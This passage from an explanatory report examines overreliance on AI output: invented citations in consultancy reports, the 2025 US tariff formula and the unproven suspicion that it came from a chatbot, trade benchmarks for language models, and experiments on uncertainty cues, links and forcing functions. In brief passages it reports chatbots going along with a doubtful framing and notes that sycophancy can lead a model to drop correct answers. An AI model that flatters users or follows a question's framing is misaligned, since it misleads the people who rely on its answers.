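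An academic quoted by RealKM said that nobody could trust the recommendations, because an AI had done "the core analysis". Deloitte had used a ChatGPT-based tool, with the department's consent, to help analyse the system's computer code. The concern is reasonable, but the invented references are not direct evidence that the code analysis was wrong, because they came from a separate task at the end of the project.

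An invented reference is evidence that the authors did not check their work carefully. Suppose half of all consultancy reports are thoroughly checked, and an invented reference survives in 1% of those reports and 20% of the rest. A reader who finds one can then be about 95% sure that the report was not thoroughly checked. These numbers are made up, but the reasoning holds whenever careful checking removes most invented references. Finding one therefore gives readers a reason to re-examine the report's other claims, even those that never relied on the missing source.

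For the remaining documents, the defence is hard to assess from the number of errors alone. An assessment of children's health largely reports research findings, so a missing study weakens the sentence that cites it, though other studies may support the same point. In a threat report, an incorrect footnote may leave readers unable to confirm that an attack happened as described. To judge the damage, somebody would have to trace each false reference to the claim it supports and see what evidence remains.

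### How invented references could spread

A fabricated citation can keep circulating after the document that introduced it has been replaced. The Australian department did not replace Deloitte's original report until 3 October 2025, about three months after the report's date. Anyone who copied a footnote from it during that time may have passed on one of the non-existent books attributed to Crawford. A later reader who found the same title in two documents could easily take the repetition as confirmation that the book exists. A language model with web search might do the same, particularly if one of the documents was on a government website.

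Policy analysts face the same danger when they take references from academic papers. The 9% in South Africa's policy and the 5% in the European report can't be used to estimate how common invented references are in recent research, because both documents became known for having them. Even a low rate would matter for long reports. Suppose one in 200 references in the recent literature is invented, and an analyst copies references from it at random without checking them. A list of 67 references would have about a 29% chance of containing at least one invented work, and a list of 500 would have about a 92% chance. Her report could contain fabricated citations even if she had never used a language model.

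## The 2025 tariff formula and the question of chatbot advice

In April 2025, the United States announced tariffs on goods from almost every country. Within a day, people noticed that popular chatbots suggested much the same way of calculating the rates, and many concluded that the White House had taken its method from one. Nobody has proved that it did. Economists also found what they consider a serious mistake in the calculation, and the evidence for that mistake is much stronger than the evidence that the method came from a chatbot.

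### The announcement

President Trump presented the tariffs on 2 April with a large board. One column listed the "Tariffs Charged to the U.S.A." by each trading partner, which supposedly included currency manipulation and trade barriers. The next column listed the new American tariffs, which ranged from 10% to 50% and were usually about half as high.

Trump called the tariffs reciprocal because "they do it to us and we do it to them". *This Is the Formula Trump's Team Used to Calculate Tariffs* (Treasury & Risk, 2025) reports that on 13 February he had ordered a broad study of other countries' tariffs, taxes, currency manipulation and other barriers. But the figures on the board did not come from such a study. *Trump's Misleading Tariff Chart* (FactCheck.org) compares the board's 39% figure for the European Union with the EU's trade-weighted average tariff, which the World Trade Organization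 (WTO) puts at 2.7%. It adds that EU countries also charge a value-added tax of about 20%, but this applies to their own products too, so it gives those products no advantage over American ones.

The writer James Surowiecki soon worked out that each country's figure was the American trade deficit with that country divided by American imports from it. The deficit is the amount by which those imports exceed American exports to the country. Confino (2025) reported in *Trump's tariff numbers appear to have been calculated through a simple math* that this calculation works for every country on the list.

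### Deriving the formula

The White House objected to Surowiecki's account and pointed to a more elaborate formula in *Reciprocal Tariff Calculations*, a short note from the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR), which conducts American trade negotiations. USTR considered it "complex, if not impossible" to work out how much each foreign tariff, tax and regulation adds to the trade deficit, so it instead calculated the tariff that would eliminate the deficit with each country.

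A tariff reduces imports in two steps. First, it raises the price of imported goods by some share of the tariff, called the pass-through (*φ*). If *φ* is 0.25, a 20% tariff raises import prices by 5%. Second, buyers respond to the higher price by buying less. Their response, *ε*, is the percentage change in imports for each 1% rise in price, so it is negative. If *ε* is −4, a 5% price rise cuts imports by 20%.

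Let *m* be imports from a country, *x* exports to it and Δ*τ* the increase in the tariff. Imports then change by Δ*τ* × *ε* × *φ* × *m*. Trade balances when the new level of imports equals exports:

*m* + Δ*τεφm* = *x*, so Δ*τ* = (*x* − *m*) / (*εφm*).

With a deficit, *x* − *m* and *ε* are both negative, so the tariff is positive. USTR gave *ε* as 4, leaving out the minus sign, and set *φ* at 0.25. Four times 0.25 is one, so the two parameters cancel:

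Δ*τ* = (*m* − *x*) / *m*.

The tariff formula reduces to the trade deficit divided by imports, as Surowiecki had found. Axios' *How to read the White House's tariff formula* (2025) told readers they could ignore both Greek letters in it.

The White House then halved the result and applied a minimum of 10%, although neither step comes from the derivation. Trump said charging the full rate "would have been tough for a lot of countries". The minimum applied even to countries with which the United States has a trade surplus, such as the United Kingdom. Some exceptions also had no basis in the formula. Canada and Mexico were exempt from this round of tariffs, and Russia avoided the 36% that the formula implied, according to CSIS's *Three Points on Trump's "Reciprocal" Tariffs*.

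The EU's rate is easy to reproduce. In 2024, the United States imported $605.8 billion of goods from the EU and ran a goods deficit of $235.6 billion with it. Dividing the deficit by the imports gives 38.9%, which the board showed as 39%. Under USTR's assumptions, a 38.9% tariff would raise import prices by 9.7%. Imports would then fall by four times that percentage, or $235.6 billion, which would eliminate the deficit. The White House announced a rate of 20%, which is half of 39%, rounded up.

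### Why a deficit does not measure trade barriers

Most of the economists who commented on the formula objected first to its purpose, before considering its parameters. A country can run a trade surplus with the United States without imposing any trade barriers. Kimberly Clausing of the Peterson Institute for International Economics gave FactCheck.org the example of an island that trades freely, sells Americans $100 of mangos and can afford only $20 of American goods. The formula gives 80%, which is halved to produce a 40% tariff, even though the island charges no tariffs. She wagered that more than 99% of international economists would reject the method.

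USTR also counted only goods, although the United States exports more services, such as software and banking, than it imports. The economist Paul Krugman points out in *Will Malignant Stupidity Kill the World Economy?* that the EU's surplus in goods is largely offset by its deficit in services. If USTR had included services, the EU's figure would have been far lower than 39%.

Even as a way to balance trade, the formula works only if nothing else changes. USTR stated this assumption, writing that it would ignore effects on exchange rates and the wider economy. But tariffs can strengthen the dollar or provoke retaliation, and both reduce American exports. If the United States had imposed the full 38.9% on the EU, imports would have fallen to $370 billion as planned, matching American exports there. If retaliation had then cut those exports by a fifth, to $296 billion, a $74 billion deficit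 would have remained.

Several researchers whose work USTR cited made the same point to FactCheck.org. Ina Simonovska said the formula was correct if the aim was a zero balance with one country and everything else stayed fixed, but that other things would change. Andrei Levchenko said estimates like his might be usable for small tariff changes on individual products but were likely to be unreliable for large tariffs on all goods.

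The formula still has some logic. WBHM's *How much will tariffs raise prices?* describes the maths as "not wholly invented", since tariffs do raise prices, and higher prices do reduce imports. But the calculation is very rough and treats bananas, oil and cars alike. Yotov (2026) and two World Bank economists have since tried to do it properly. They estimated separate responses to price for different products and trading partners, then calculated the uniform tariff on each country that would balance trade with it. For most countries, the resulting tariff was significantly smaller than the one announced in April 2025.

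### The wrong pass-through

Two days after the announcement, Kevin Corinth and Stan Veuger, economists at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, reported an error in the formula. *President Trump's Tariff Formula Makes No Economic Sense* (2025) argues that the pass-through parameter should have been 0.945, not 0.25.

USTR took its figure from research by Alberto Cavallo and colleagues on earlier American tariffs. They found that tariffs passed "almost fully" into import prices, which American companies pay at the border, but the evidence was mixed for retail prices, which customers pay in the shop. The two can differ because a retailer may pay the whole tariff and accept a smaller profit. USTR used a value for retail prices, but its formula needs the one for import prices, because its *ε* measures how imports respond to import prices.

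With the corrected value, *ε* × *φ* is 4 × 0.945, or 3.78, so every tariff falls to a little over a quarter of its former level before the 10% minimum applies. Vietnam's falls from 46% to 12.2% and Lesotho's from 50% to 13.2%, the highest on the corrected list. Only 12 of the 57 trading partners that faced tariffs above 10% would still face them.

The EU's tariff would fall to the minimum. The table shows how its rate depends on the two parameters, before rounding:

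| Response to price (*ε*, without the minus sign) | Pass-through (*φ*) | Tariff that balances trade | Half of that | Rate after the 10% minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 38.9% | 19.4% | 19.4% |
| 4 | 0.945 | 10.3% | 5.1% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 77.8% | 38.9% | 38.9% |
| 2 | 0.945 | 20.6% | 10.3% | 10.3% |

The rows with *ε* at 2 matter because a White House official, replying anonymously on 8 April, said that 2 might be more reasonable than 4. The official said USTR had been cautious in using 4, since 2 would have doubled the tariffs, and defended the retail figure on the grounds that people choose cars by the prices they pay. Corinth and Veuger quote this reply in AEI's *Trump's Tariff Formula Is Still Wrong* (2025) and treat it as a sign of how weak the calculation's foundations were.

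The official's argument about car buyers would require changing *ε* too. Suppose a 1% tariff raises import prices by 0.945% and so cuts imports by 3.78%, while retail prices rise by only 0.25%. Imports then fall by about 15% for each 1% rise in retail prices (3.78 divided by 0.25). Putting 15 and 0.25 into the formula gives almost the same low tariffs as 4 and 0.945. USTR got high tariffs because it combined the response to import prices, 4, with the pass-through into retail prices, 0.25.

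Brent Neiman, who worked on the research that USTR used, supported the critique. He wrote in the New York Times that USTR should have used a value closer to his team's 95%, which would have cut the tariffs to as little as a quarter of their size. Economists dispute the right value of *ε*, but the case against 0.25 is very strong.

With the corrected pass-through, the formula implies that a 20% tariff would cut imports from the EU by about 76%, to $148 billion, and turn the American deficit of $236 billion into a surplus of about $222 billion. This shows that the announced rate does not fit the stated goal, but it is not a forecast, for the reasons Levchenko gave.

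Fortune's *Trump's tariff formula was rigged to get inflated rates* (2025) reports the same think tank's harsher interpretation, that the high rates were intended. The values 4 and 0.25 multiply to exactly one, which is consistent with that interpretation. If somebody chose 0.25 to justify a ratio the White House had already settled on, the choice was deliberate and didn't require a chatbot.

### What the chatbots answered

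The suspicion of AI use began on the social network X. One user, the cryptocurrency trader Jordan Fish, asked ChatGPT for a tariff rule that would put the United States on an even playing field, and told it to "set a minimum of ten percent". ChatGPT's answer was to divide the trade deficit by total imports. The answer included a caveat that this "blunt, proportional rule" ignored retaliation, supply chains and how buyers respond to prices. Futurism's *Trump Tariffs Show Signs of Being Written by AI* reports the exchange and quotes "Confirmed, ChatGPT", the reaction of Wojtek Kopczuk, an editor of the Journal of Public Economics.

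The technology website The Verge ran a slightly broader test the day after the announcement. Preston's *Trump's new tariff math looks a lot like ChatGPT's* describes putting two questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. One question used the wording from X. The other followed the government's language and asked for "an easy way" to calculate tariffs that would eliminate each bilateral deficit. All four chatbots gave the same basic suggestion.

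Grok and Claude proposed halving the result, much as the White House had done. When Preston asked for a 10% baseline, the chatbots disagreed about whether to add it to the other tariff. They all mentioned complications, and Gemini gave a page of reasons why the approach could backfire, including that many economists doubt tariffs can balance trade at all.

Computing's *White House appears to use AI in tariff rate calculations* describes a different question put to ChatGPT. The model produced a figure for Cambodia from the trade imbalance. When the journalist pointed out the mistake, it withdrew the figure and answered that a proper analysis would look at Cambodia's actual tariffs. This was better advice, although sycophancy can also make a model abandon correct answers.

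The claim became stronger as it spread. Preston wrote, "We don't know that Trump's team turned to an AI tool". But Dawn's *Trump's new tariff math looks a lot like ChatGPT's* (2025), a newspaper report of the same test, cited The Verge as saying that the rates "were decided" on the basis of a chatbot calculation. Computing raised its suspicion in the headline but wrote "we can't know" in the text. Fortune's *Trump's tariff formula has fancy Greek symbols. No one is sure why* (2025) called AI use the "best guess so far". Much of the coverage drew on the same posts and the same test, but readers who saw several of these reports could easily have taken them for independent evidence.

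### How much the match proves

The test compared the White House's formula with answers to a question that already contained the White House's goal. Anyone who wants an easy way to set a tariff that brings a bilateral deficit to zero has few formulas to choose from. The deficit has to be turned into a percentage, and imports are the obvious divisor because the tariff applies to them. A student, a trade official or a language model would probably arrive at the same ratio. Gizmodo's *Did Trump Use ChatGPT to Determine Disastrous New Tariffs?* also finds the match unsurprising, because chatbots imitate what people often write online.

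The goal was the unusual choice, and the test can't show where the goal came from. People wrote the prompts after 2 April, when they already knew what answer they were looking for. Someone who had asked in March how to measure other countries' trade barriers might have received very different advice.

The more likely officials were to choose this formula without AI, the less the match suggests that they used a chatbot. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that officials took the method from a chatbot, and a 90% chance that they would have ended up with this formula if they had. The match raises her estimate to only 27% if officials working without AI would have chosen the formula 60% of the time, but to 69% if they would have chosen it 10% of the time. These probabilities are invented, but the first case seems much closer to the truth because the ratio follows so directly from the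 goal.

The halving is a little more informative, because the maths does not require it. But only two of the four chatbots suggested it, and half is the first discount most people would think of. The 10% minimum is not evidence where the user put it in the prompt. The chatbots may also have found the answer online. Surowiecki had posted his method on X before the test, and Preston does not say whether the chatbots could search the web.

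Signs of haste in USTR's note are equally hard to interpret. The note takes the pass-through from Cavallo and colleagues but omits their study from the reference list, which includes another paper that the text never mentions. Krugman thought the note read like the work of a student who hadn't done the reading. His first guess was that a junior staffer had written it with a couple of hours' notice, and his second was a chatbot. But people often leave works out of reference lists, and unlike the invented references in South Africa's AI policy, USTR's sources include real papers whose authors answered questions about them.

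Officials' statements also reveal little about whether AI was used. The White House first credited the formula to the Council of Economic Advisers, as did Trump's adviser Peter Navarro. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, mentioned the council when he defended the formula on television. But the council's chairman, Stephen Miran, said the president had chosen a formula "suggested by someone else in the administration". Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, pointed to USTR, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, denied any involvement. AEI, which collected most of these statements, suggests, perhaps rightly, that nobody wanted to admit to creating the formula. None of the statements mentions AI. The objection to Surowiecki's account was about the arithmetic, so it was not a denial of AI use.

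The use of a chatbot therefore remains unproven. Records from before 2 April could settle the matter, such as a saved conversation in which an official asks for the method, an email that passes on the answer, or early drafts that show how the formula developed. A statement from whoever proposed the formula could also settle it, as Deloitte's letter confirmed the suspicion in the Australian welfare case. More tests of chatbots can't settle it. Giving trade economists the same goal without showing them the formula, and counting how many produce the same ratio, would help somewhat, but only by improving the estimate of how likely a match was without AI.

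If an official did use a chatbot, the failure would differ from a fabricated citation, because the ratio correctly answers the question in the prompts. The chatbots went along with a doubtful goal, much as models in He's benchmark tend to follow a question's framing, but they also attached warnings that the official would have had to ignore. Asking all four would not have helped much, because their agreement on the ratio was not evidence that it measured trade barriers.

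### What publication made possible

Whoever devised the formula, outsiders quickly found the disputed parameter. Trump announced the tariffs on a Wednesday, AEI published its critique that Friday, and *Trump tariffs based on massive error, conservative think tank says* (Axios, 2025) had reported it to a general audience by Sunday. The White House replied the following Tuesday.

Surowiecki could recover the ratio from the rates on the board, but he could not recover the pass-through value of 0.25 that USTR had used, because it had cancelled out of the formula. Corinth and Veuger could find the mistake because USTR had published the value and named the study behind it.

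They also knew what to look for. As with the travel survey in the briefing on free buses, the source for the pass-through figure was real, but the figure measured something else. A reader who checked only that the study by Cavallo and colleagues existed would have missed the error. Finding it required reading the study, noticing the two kinds of price, and knowing which one the formula needed. Trade economists could do this quickly, and many had reason to try because the tariffs affected almost every country.

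Publishing the formula exposed the mistake, but the White House kept the value and defended it anonymously. The rates later changed for other reasons. The outside check came after the announcement, when share prices had already fallen. One trade economist would probably have found the same problem in a day's review before the 2 April announcement.

### What became of the tariffs

By 4 April, the American stock market had lost 9% of its value. The Tax Foundation, a research organisation, estimated early on that all of Trump's tariffs together would raise taxes by roughly $2,100 per household in 2025, but the planned rates behind that estimate soon changed.

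The higher rates were due to start on 9 April, but Trump signed an order modifying them that day, and several more followed over the next months. USTR now lists agreements, joint statements or frameworks with about 20 trading partners, including the EU, Japan, Vietnam and China. The formula seems to have served mainly as a starting point for bargaining.

Companies also challenged the tariffs in court, arguing that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the 1977 law Trump had relied on, did not allow a president to impose tariffs, or at least not such broad ones. In May 2025, the Court of International Trade blocked the tariffs nationwide, but they stayed in force during the appeal, according to Miller & Chevalier's *What You Need to Know About Reciprocal Tariffs*. Because the challenge concerned the president's powers, the companies did not need to show that the arithmetic was wrong.

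On 20 February 2026, Trump signed an order ending certain tariffs imposed under that law and introduced a temporary surcharge on imports under another, Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. Elevate GA's *Trump Tariff Tracker* (2026), updated in April, shows that the surcharge exempted goods including certain minerals, medicines, energy products and aircraft parts. Separate tariffs applied to particular industries, such as 25% on some computer chips.

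### Tests of language models on trade

Researchers have tested language models on trade much more carefully than the journalists could in April 2025, though on different questions. *TRADEVERSE* (Banerjee and Dasgupta, 2026) uses the minutes of WTO meetings at which countries complain about each other's trade measures. It covers 1,170 disputes from 1995 to 2026, some discussed for more than 15 years. Six models that anyone can download had to name the products in dispute, identify the defending country when its name was hidden, and write that country's final statement.

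The models correctly identified the country 81% to 93% of the time, even with every country's name hidden. All six did worse on non-Western countries, by 7 to 17 percentage points. Banerjee and Dasgupta suggest that this is because the models may have been trained on more data about Western countries. The minutes are public, so the models may have recognised some disputes instead of working out the answer.

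The models did less well at naming the products. The best F1 score, the measure used to evaluate Consult, was 0.66, and several models listed many products that were not in dispute. Their final statements were fluent and suitably diplomatic but shared little specific content with what the countries had actually said. An official could easily mistake such a statement for a good forecast of another government's position. But a diplomat can often defend the same position in several ways, so a statement that differs from the real one isn't necessarily bad.

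Customs classification is a more practical test. A product needs a code from an international system before a tariff can be charged. The first six digits are the same worldwide, and countries add up to four more. A wrong code can lead to the wrong duty, a delayed shipment or a fine. The rules are public, but one can change how another applies. For example, plastic thread for a 3D printer belongs with other plastic threads, but a model that uses only the material to classify it will put it with raw plastic.

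Yang, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *HSCodeComp*, collected 632 products from an online shopping platform and had experts assign the codes. Yuvraj and Devarakonda (2025), in *ATLAS*, used American customs rulings and trained a model specially for the task. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification*, returned to the shopping products with a system that takes a model through the rules in a fixed order:

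| Test | System | Six digits right | Ten digits right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-5 with product images | 60.0% | 29.3% |
| Yang and colleagues | Best agent, using GPT-5 and web search | 62.4% | 46.8% |
| Yuvraj and Devarakonda | Specially trained Llama 3.3 70B | 57.5% | 40% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Fixed sequence of steps, using Qwen3.6-plus | 64.2% | Not the main measure |

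Human experts got 95% of the ten-digit codes right in the first of these tests. Giving the best agent the experts' written decision rules lowered its score from 46.8% to 43.8%. The rows are only roughly comparable, because developers have since replaced the models behind the 2025 results and the task using American rulings differs from the one using shopping products.

Some of the models' apparent mistakes may be errors in the answer key. Zhang and colleagues, some of whom work for Chinese customs, examined all 226 products on which their system disagreed with the expected six-digit code. They concluded that a considerable number of the expected codes may break the classification rules, but they were judging their own system's answers and call the finding preliminary. They also report that a model asked directly for a code may follow one rule, overlook another that takes priority, and produce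 a fluent explanation that cites the rules. It may even invent a code. An importer could detect an invented code in seconds by looking it up, but would need to know the rules to recognize that a real code with a plausible explanation is wrong.

Political slant seems to be a smaller problem in trade than in other fields. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on the direction of economic effects that supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would predict differently. On average, the models were about 10 points more accurate when the published finding favoured intervention. In trade, the gap was only one point. The gap does not measure how often the models were right about tariffs, since they could be equally wrong in both directions.

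Simulated tariff negotiations also show why reaching a deal is a poor measure of success. In *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026), models represent six imaginary countries that bargain over tariffs and supplies, and a simulation then carries out the deals they sign. Models that reasoned step by step reached agreement 75% of the time, but their countries' economies ended with a score of only 57.1 out of 100. Models that also adjusted their strategy to the results of earlier deals scored 68.8. A deal could be worth little because the exporter couldn't produce enough, or because it took supplies from a third country. The simulated economy follows fixed rules that Kong and colleagues chose for the test, and they warn against using the scores as policy advice.

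None of these tests measures whether a model can find a mistake like USTR's. Researchers could give a model the note and the study by Cavallo and colleagues, and check whether it points out that the 0.25 figure is for retail prices. But AEI's critique is probably in the training data of models trained since April 2025, so a fair test would need a similar mistake that nobody has written about yet.

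## What reduces overreliance in daily work

A trade economist could have checked the tariff formula before the announcement, but few offices can send every claim to a specialist. Researchers have therefore tested remedies that don't require one, such as having the model indicate its uncertainty, explain its answer or link to its sources. Many of these change how often people accept a model's answers, but fewer help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

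### Why more rejection is not enough

Take the analyst who received 100 answers and accepted 88 of the 90 right ones and 8 of the 10 wrong ones. Suppose her office adds a warning to every answer, and she responds by rejecting a quarter of the answers she would have accepted, without knowing which are wrong. The table compares this with a remedy that exposes two of the errors:

| | No remedy | Warning on every answer | Remedy that exposes errors |
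|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 90) | 88 | 66 | 88 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 10) | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Overreliance rate | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| Underreliance rate | 2% | 27% | 2% |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 8.3% | 8.3% | 6.4% |

The warning leaves her paper with the same share of wrong answers as before, and she has to replace 22 right answers by other means. Asking the model a quarter fewer questions would have had the same result. A study that reported only the overreliance rate would still rank the warning equal to the other remedy.

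If accepting a wrong answer is twenty times as bad as rejecting a right one, the warning reduces the harm from 162 units to 144, and the remedy that exposes errors reduces it to 122. A fair test therefore has to measure both how often people accept wrong answers and how often they reject right ones. It also has to measure how much time the remedy takes.

### Stating uncertainty in the answer

If a model indicates how sure it is, readers can focus on the doubtful answers. People respond to such wording. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), participants relied on answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time and on answers beginning "I am certain it's" 96% of the time.

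Two experiments tested whether stated uncertainty helps people who can read the whole answer and look things up. In 2023, researchers gave 404 people eight hard yes/no medical questions, most of them with answers from Microsoft's Copilot (*I'm Not Sure, But…*, 2024). Villavicencio, Pan and Wang gave 192 graduates without medical jobs similar questions with answers from GPT-4o mini (*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, 2026). In both experiments, the models were wrong on half of the questions.

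| Experiment | What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | No AI (reached the same answer alone) | 77.9% | 35.3% |
| 2023 | Plain answer | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| 2023 | "I'm not sure, but…" on half of the answers | 90.2% | 52.2% |
| 2023 | "There is uncertainty, but…" on half of the answers | 88.7% | 59.9% |
| 2026 | Plain answer | 82.7% | 51.7% |
| 2026 | One uncertainty score for the whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% |
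| 2026 | A score for each reasoning step | 82.0% | 51.9% |
| 2026 | Red shading on uncertain words | 88.6% | 57.3% |

In the 2023 experiment, having the model express doubt in the first person cut acceptance of wrong answers by 15 percentage points without reducing acceptance of right ones. This is surprising because the researchers added the doubts at random, so the wording gave no clue to which answers were wrong. The doubts seem to have worked by prompting participants to search the web themselves, which they reported doing for 34% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23% of those that did not. Expressing doubt would help less where a search turns up nothing better than the model's answer.

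People without AI still did best overall. They got 74.2% of answers right, compared with 72.8% for people given first-person doubt and 63.9% for people given plain answers, and they took about half a minute less per question. But few offices would use a model that is wrong half the time. If the rates in the table held for a better model, people given plain answers would overtake people without AI once the model was right about 75% of the time, and people given first-person doubt would overtake them at about 58%.

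The displays in the 2026 experiment did not make people significantly more accurate. Shading uncertain words led them to agree with the model more often overall. When each reasoning step had a score, participants opened links on 32% of questions instead of 56%, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. Some may have treated the diagram of scores as a substitute for checking. Villavicencio and colleagues point out that models often report high confidence when they are wrong, so such a display provides little useful information.

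Readers also disagree about what a confidence figure means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users about labels such as "85% confidence". Some took the figure as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer.

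In an experiment by the same team, 5,151 American adults each rated the accuracy of one chatbot answer on a five-point scale. Answers marked as high confidence averaged 3.77, and those marked as low confidence averaged 3.62. The difference in average ratings between right and wrong answers was just as small, although one of the wrong answers gave a starting dose of a blood pressure drug that was five times too high. The ratings do not show how many people would have acted on the answers.

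Stated doubt has drawbacks too. People who saw a system express doubt in the first person were less willing to use it again. Warren and colleagues also cite a study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but led people to reject more correct answers, as the blanket warning does in the example.

### Explanations and links to sources

An explanation should let the reader follow the reasoning and find the fault in it. A link should let her compare the answer with evidence that the model did not write. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested both on 308 people, who each answered eight yes/no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. In a pilot test, fewer than half of the participants had answered these questions correctly. The model's answer was wrong half the time, and came with an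 explanation, three links, both or neither:

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Minutes spent (right / wrong answer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 1.05 / 0.89 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 1.08 / 1.05 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 1.24 / 1.39 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 1.30 / 1.44 |

Explanations made people more likely to accept the answer, whether it was right or wrong. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five earlier studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. An explanation that sets out the inputs to the annual cost lets an analyst catch the mistake in the bus briefing with one multiplication. An explanation of why cheaper travel should create 5,000 jobs would sound plausible without making that figure easier to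 check.

Some explanations contradicted the answers they were meant to support. One wrong answer said that Brazil has two thirds of its continent's population, but the explanation gave figures of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation was contradictory, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. The contradictions occurred on only three questions, so something else about those questions may explain part of the difference.

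Software could search for such contradictions and highlight them, as the same paper proposes. It could also show where several answers to the same question disagree. But because models' errors are often correlated, agreement would be only weak evidence that the answers are correct.

Links performed better than explanations. They cut acceptance of wrong answers by 10 percentage points without reducing acceptance of right ones, though people took 11 seconds longer when the answer was right and 30 seconds longer when it was wrong. People opened a link in only about a quarter of cases, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. Even when they opened one, they accepted 63% of the wrong answers, compared with 76% when they did not. Those who clicked may have been more careful to begin with.

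The links in this experiment led to real pages that mostly contained accurate information. Several participants wrote that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible, so an invented reference could increase overreliance. Other people may judge a source by its title. In the 2023 experiment on medical questions, one participant assumed the answer was right if a link's title agreed with it.

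Whether an office should show explanations as well as links depends on the stakes. If the acceptance rates in the table held for a model that was right nine times in ten, people who saw both would make about 74 sound decisions out of 100, compared with 69 for people who saw only links. But if accepting a wrong answer counts as 20 units of harm and rejecting a right one counts as 1, showing only links does less harm, with a total of 160 units compared with 172. One compromise is to put the links above the explanation, so that readers see the evidence first.

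### Deciding before seeing the answer

Designers can also make people think before they accept an answer. A "cognitive forcing function" interrupts the user, for example by hiding the model's advice until she has committed to her own answer. In a 2021 experiment, Buçinca and colleagues found that these interruptions reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations of the advice did, but people disliked the versions that worked best.

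Later results are mixed. According to *AI Watchdog*, forcing functions have worked more reliably than explanations in one-off decisions, but three of them failed to reduce bias when 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They worked especially poorly for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which forcing functions made automation bias worse and links this to "alert fatigue" among physicians.

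*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on writing tasks that resemble office work. A model gave 214 people a plan and a matching draft for each of five tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Before giving their verdict, some participants answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some considered how the result would change if a step were different, some did both, and some did neither.

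People who examined the assumptions accepted the fewest flawed plans, and those who considered the "what if" questions accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was statistically clear, but neither group differed clearly from people who answered no extra questions. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that questions about assumptions reduce overreliance most effectively, but the result shows only that these questions work better than "what if" questions.

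Participants nevertheless rated the "what if" questions as more helpful. An office that surveyed its staff to choose between the two would probably choose the one that performed worse.

All of these participants had seen the plan and draft before they answered the questions. An analyst who writes an estimate before consulting the model has something independent to compare with its answer, as did the medical students with their own notes and the more careful participants in Liu and colleagues' study. Neither case proves that writing first reduces overreliance. Liu and colleagues also warn that forcing functions can increase workload and make people reject good advice.

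### Warnings, training and second models

Most chatbots carry a notice that they can make mistakes. Villavicencio and colleagues observe that users often accept wrong answers anyway, but they also cite research by Metzger and colleagues in which disclaimers about a model's limits reduced excessive trust. However, lower trust does not always mean less reliance, as Skitka's flight simulator study showed.

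A general notice also doesn't identify which answers are wrong, so if it has any effect, it may make people reject more answers, whether right or wrong. Working conditions can also undermine it. Ibrahim and colleagues note that when organisations treat AI systems as authoritative, they signal to staff that oversight is unnecessary. A manager who allows ten minutes to review a briefing with forty claims sends the same signal, despite the notice.

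Instruction alone worked poorly in the older systems that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed and at Deloitte in Australia. Practice with feedback is more promising. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, feedback helped people judge the assistant. Feedback combined with payment also made people more careful with the puzzles. An office could have staff review old memos with errors that are now known, then show them what they missed, so that they get feedback within the hour instead of years later.

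A second model can act as a critic, but its objections need checking too. Suppose ten claims in a set of 100 are wrong, and the critic flags six of them. If 36% of its objections are correct, the rate that one reviewer achieved on computer code, it flags about 17 claims in total. An analyst who deletes them all removes six wrong claims and about 11 right ones.

Showing people the case against an answer has a similar weakness. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, reading arguments for both answers helped people when the model was wrong but not overall, so it must have hurt them when the model was right. A critic is more useful when the analyst gives it a narrow task, such as Okumura's request to reconsider causal claims, and investigates each objection.

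### A review procedure for one memo

Links and first-person statements of doubt helped mainly by leading people to outside evidence, and explanations helped when they made a mistake easy to see. A review of a policy memo can use both effects. For the memo on free bus travel, the review could have five steps.

**The analyst writes a first estimate.** Before she opens the model, she notes her own rough figures and the topics the memo should cover. She might guess that 600,000 young people would each make one extra journey a week at about £1.50, or about £47 million a year. The model's £24 million would then immediately look wrong. She keeps the note unchanged so that she and her manager can see how much the model's output changed her views.

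**She separates the claims and sorts them** by how hard each is to check and what would happen if it were wrong. She checks all the easy ones, even those that matter little. She sends claims that are hard to check and important to the decision, such as the 30% rise in journeys, to a specialist. She can delete hard-to-check claims that don't affect the decision, since that is quicker than verifying them. If nobody can check an important claim, such as the 5,000 jobs, she should say in the memo that no reliable estimate exists or give a wide range with its assumptions.

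**She opens every source.** She finds the passage that supports each claim and copies it next to the claim. This would expose both the invented evaluation and the misreported survey, which a check for broken links could miss.

**She recalculates the key figures** from the numbers in the sources, not those in the draft, and gets £42 million. She also traces each input used in the figures that decide the recommendation.

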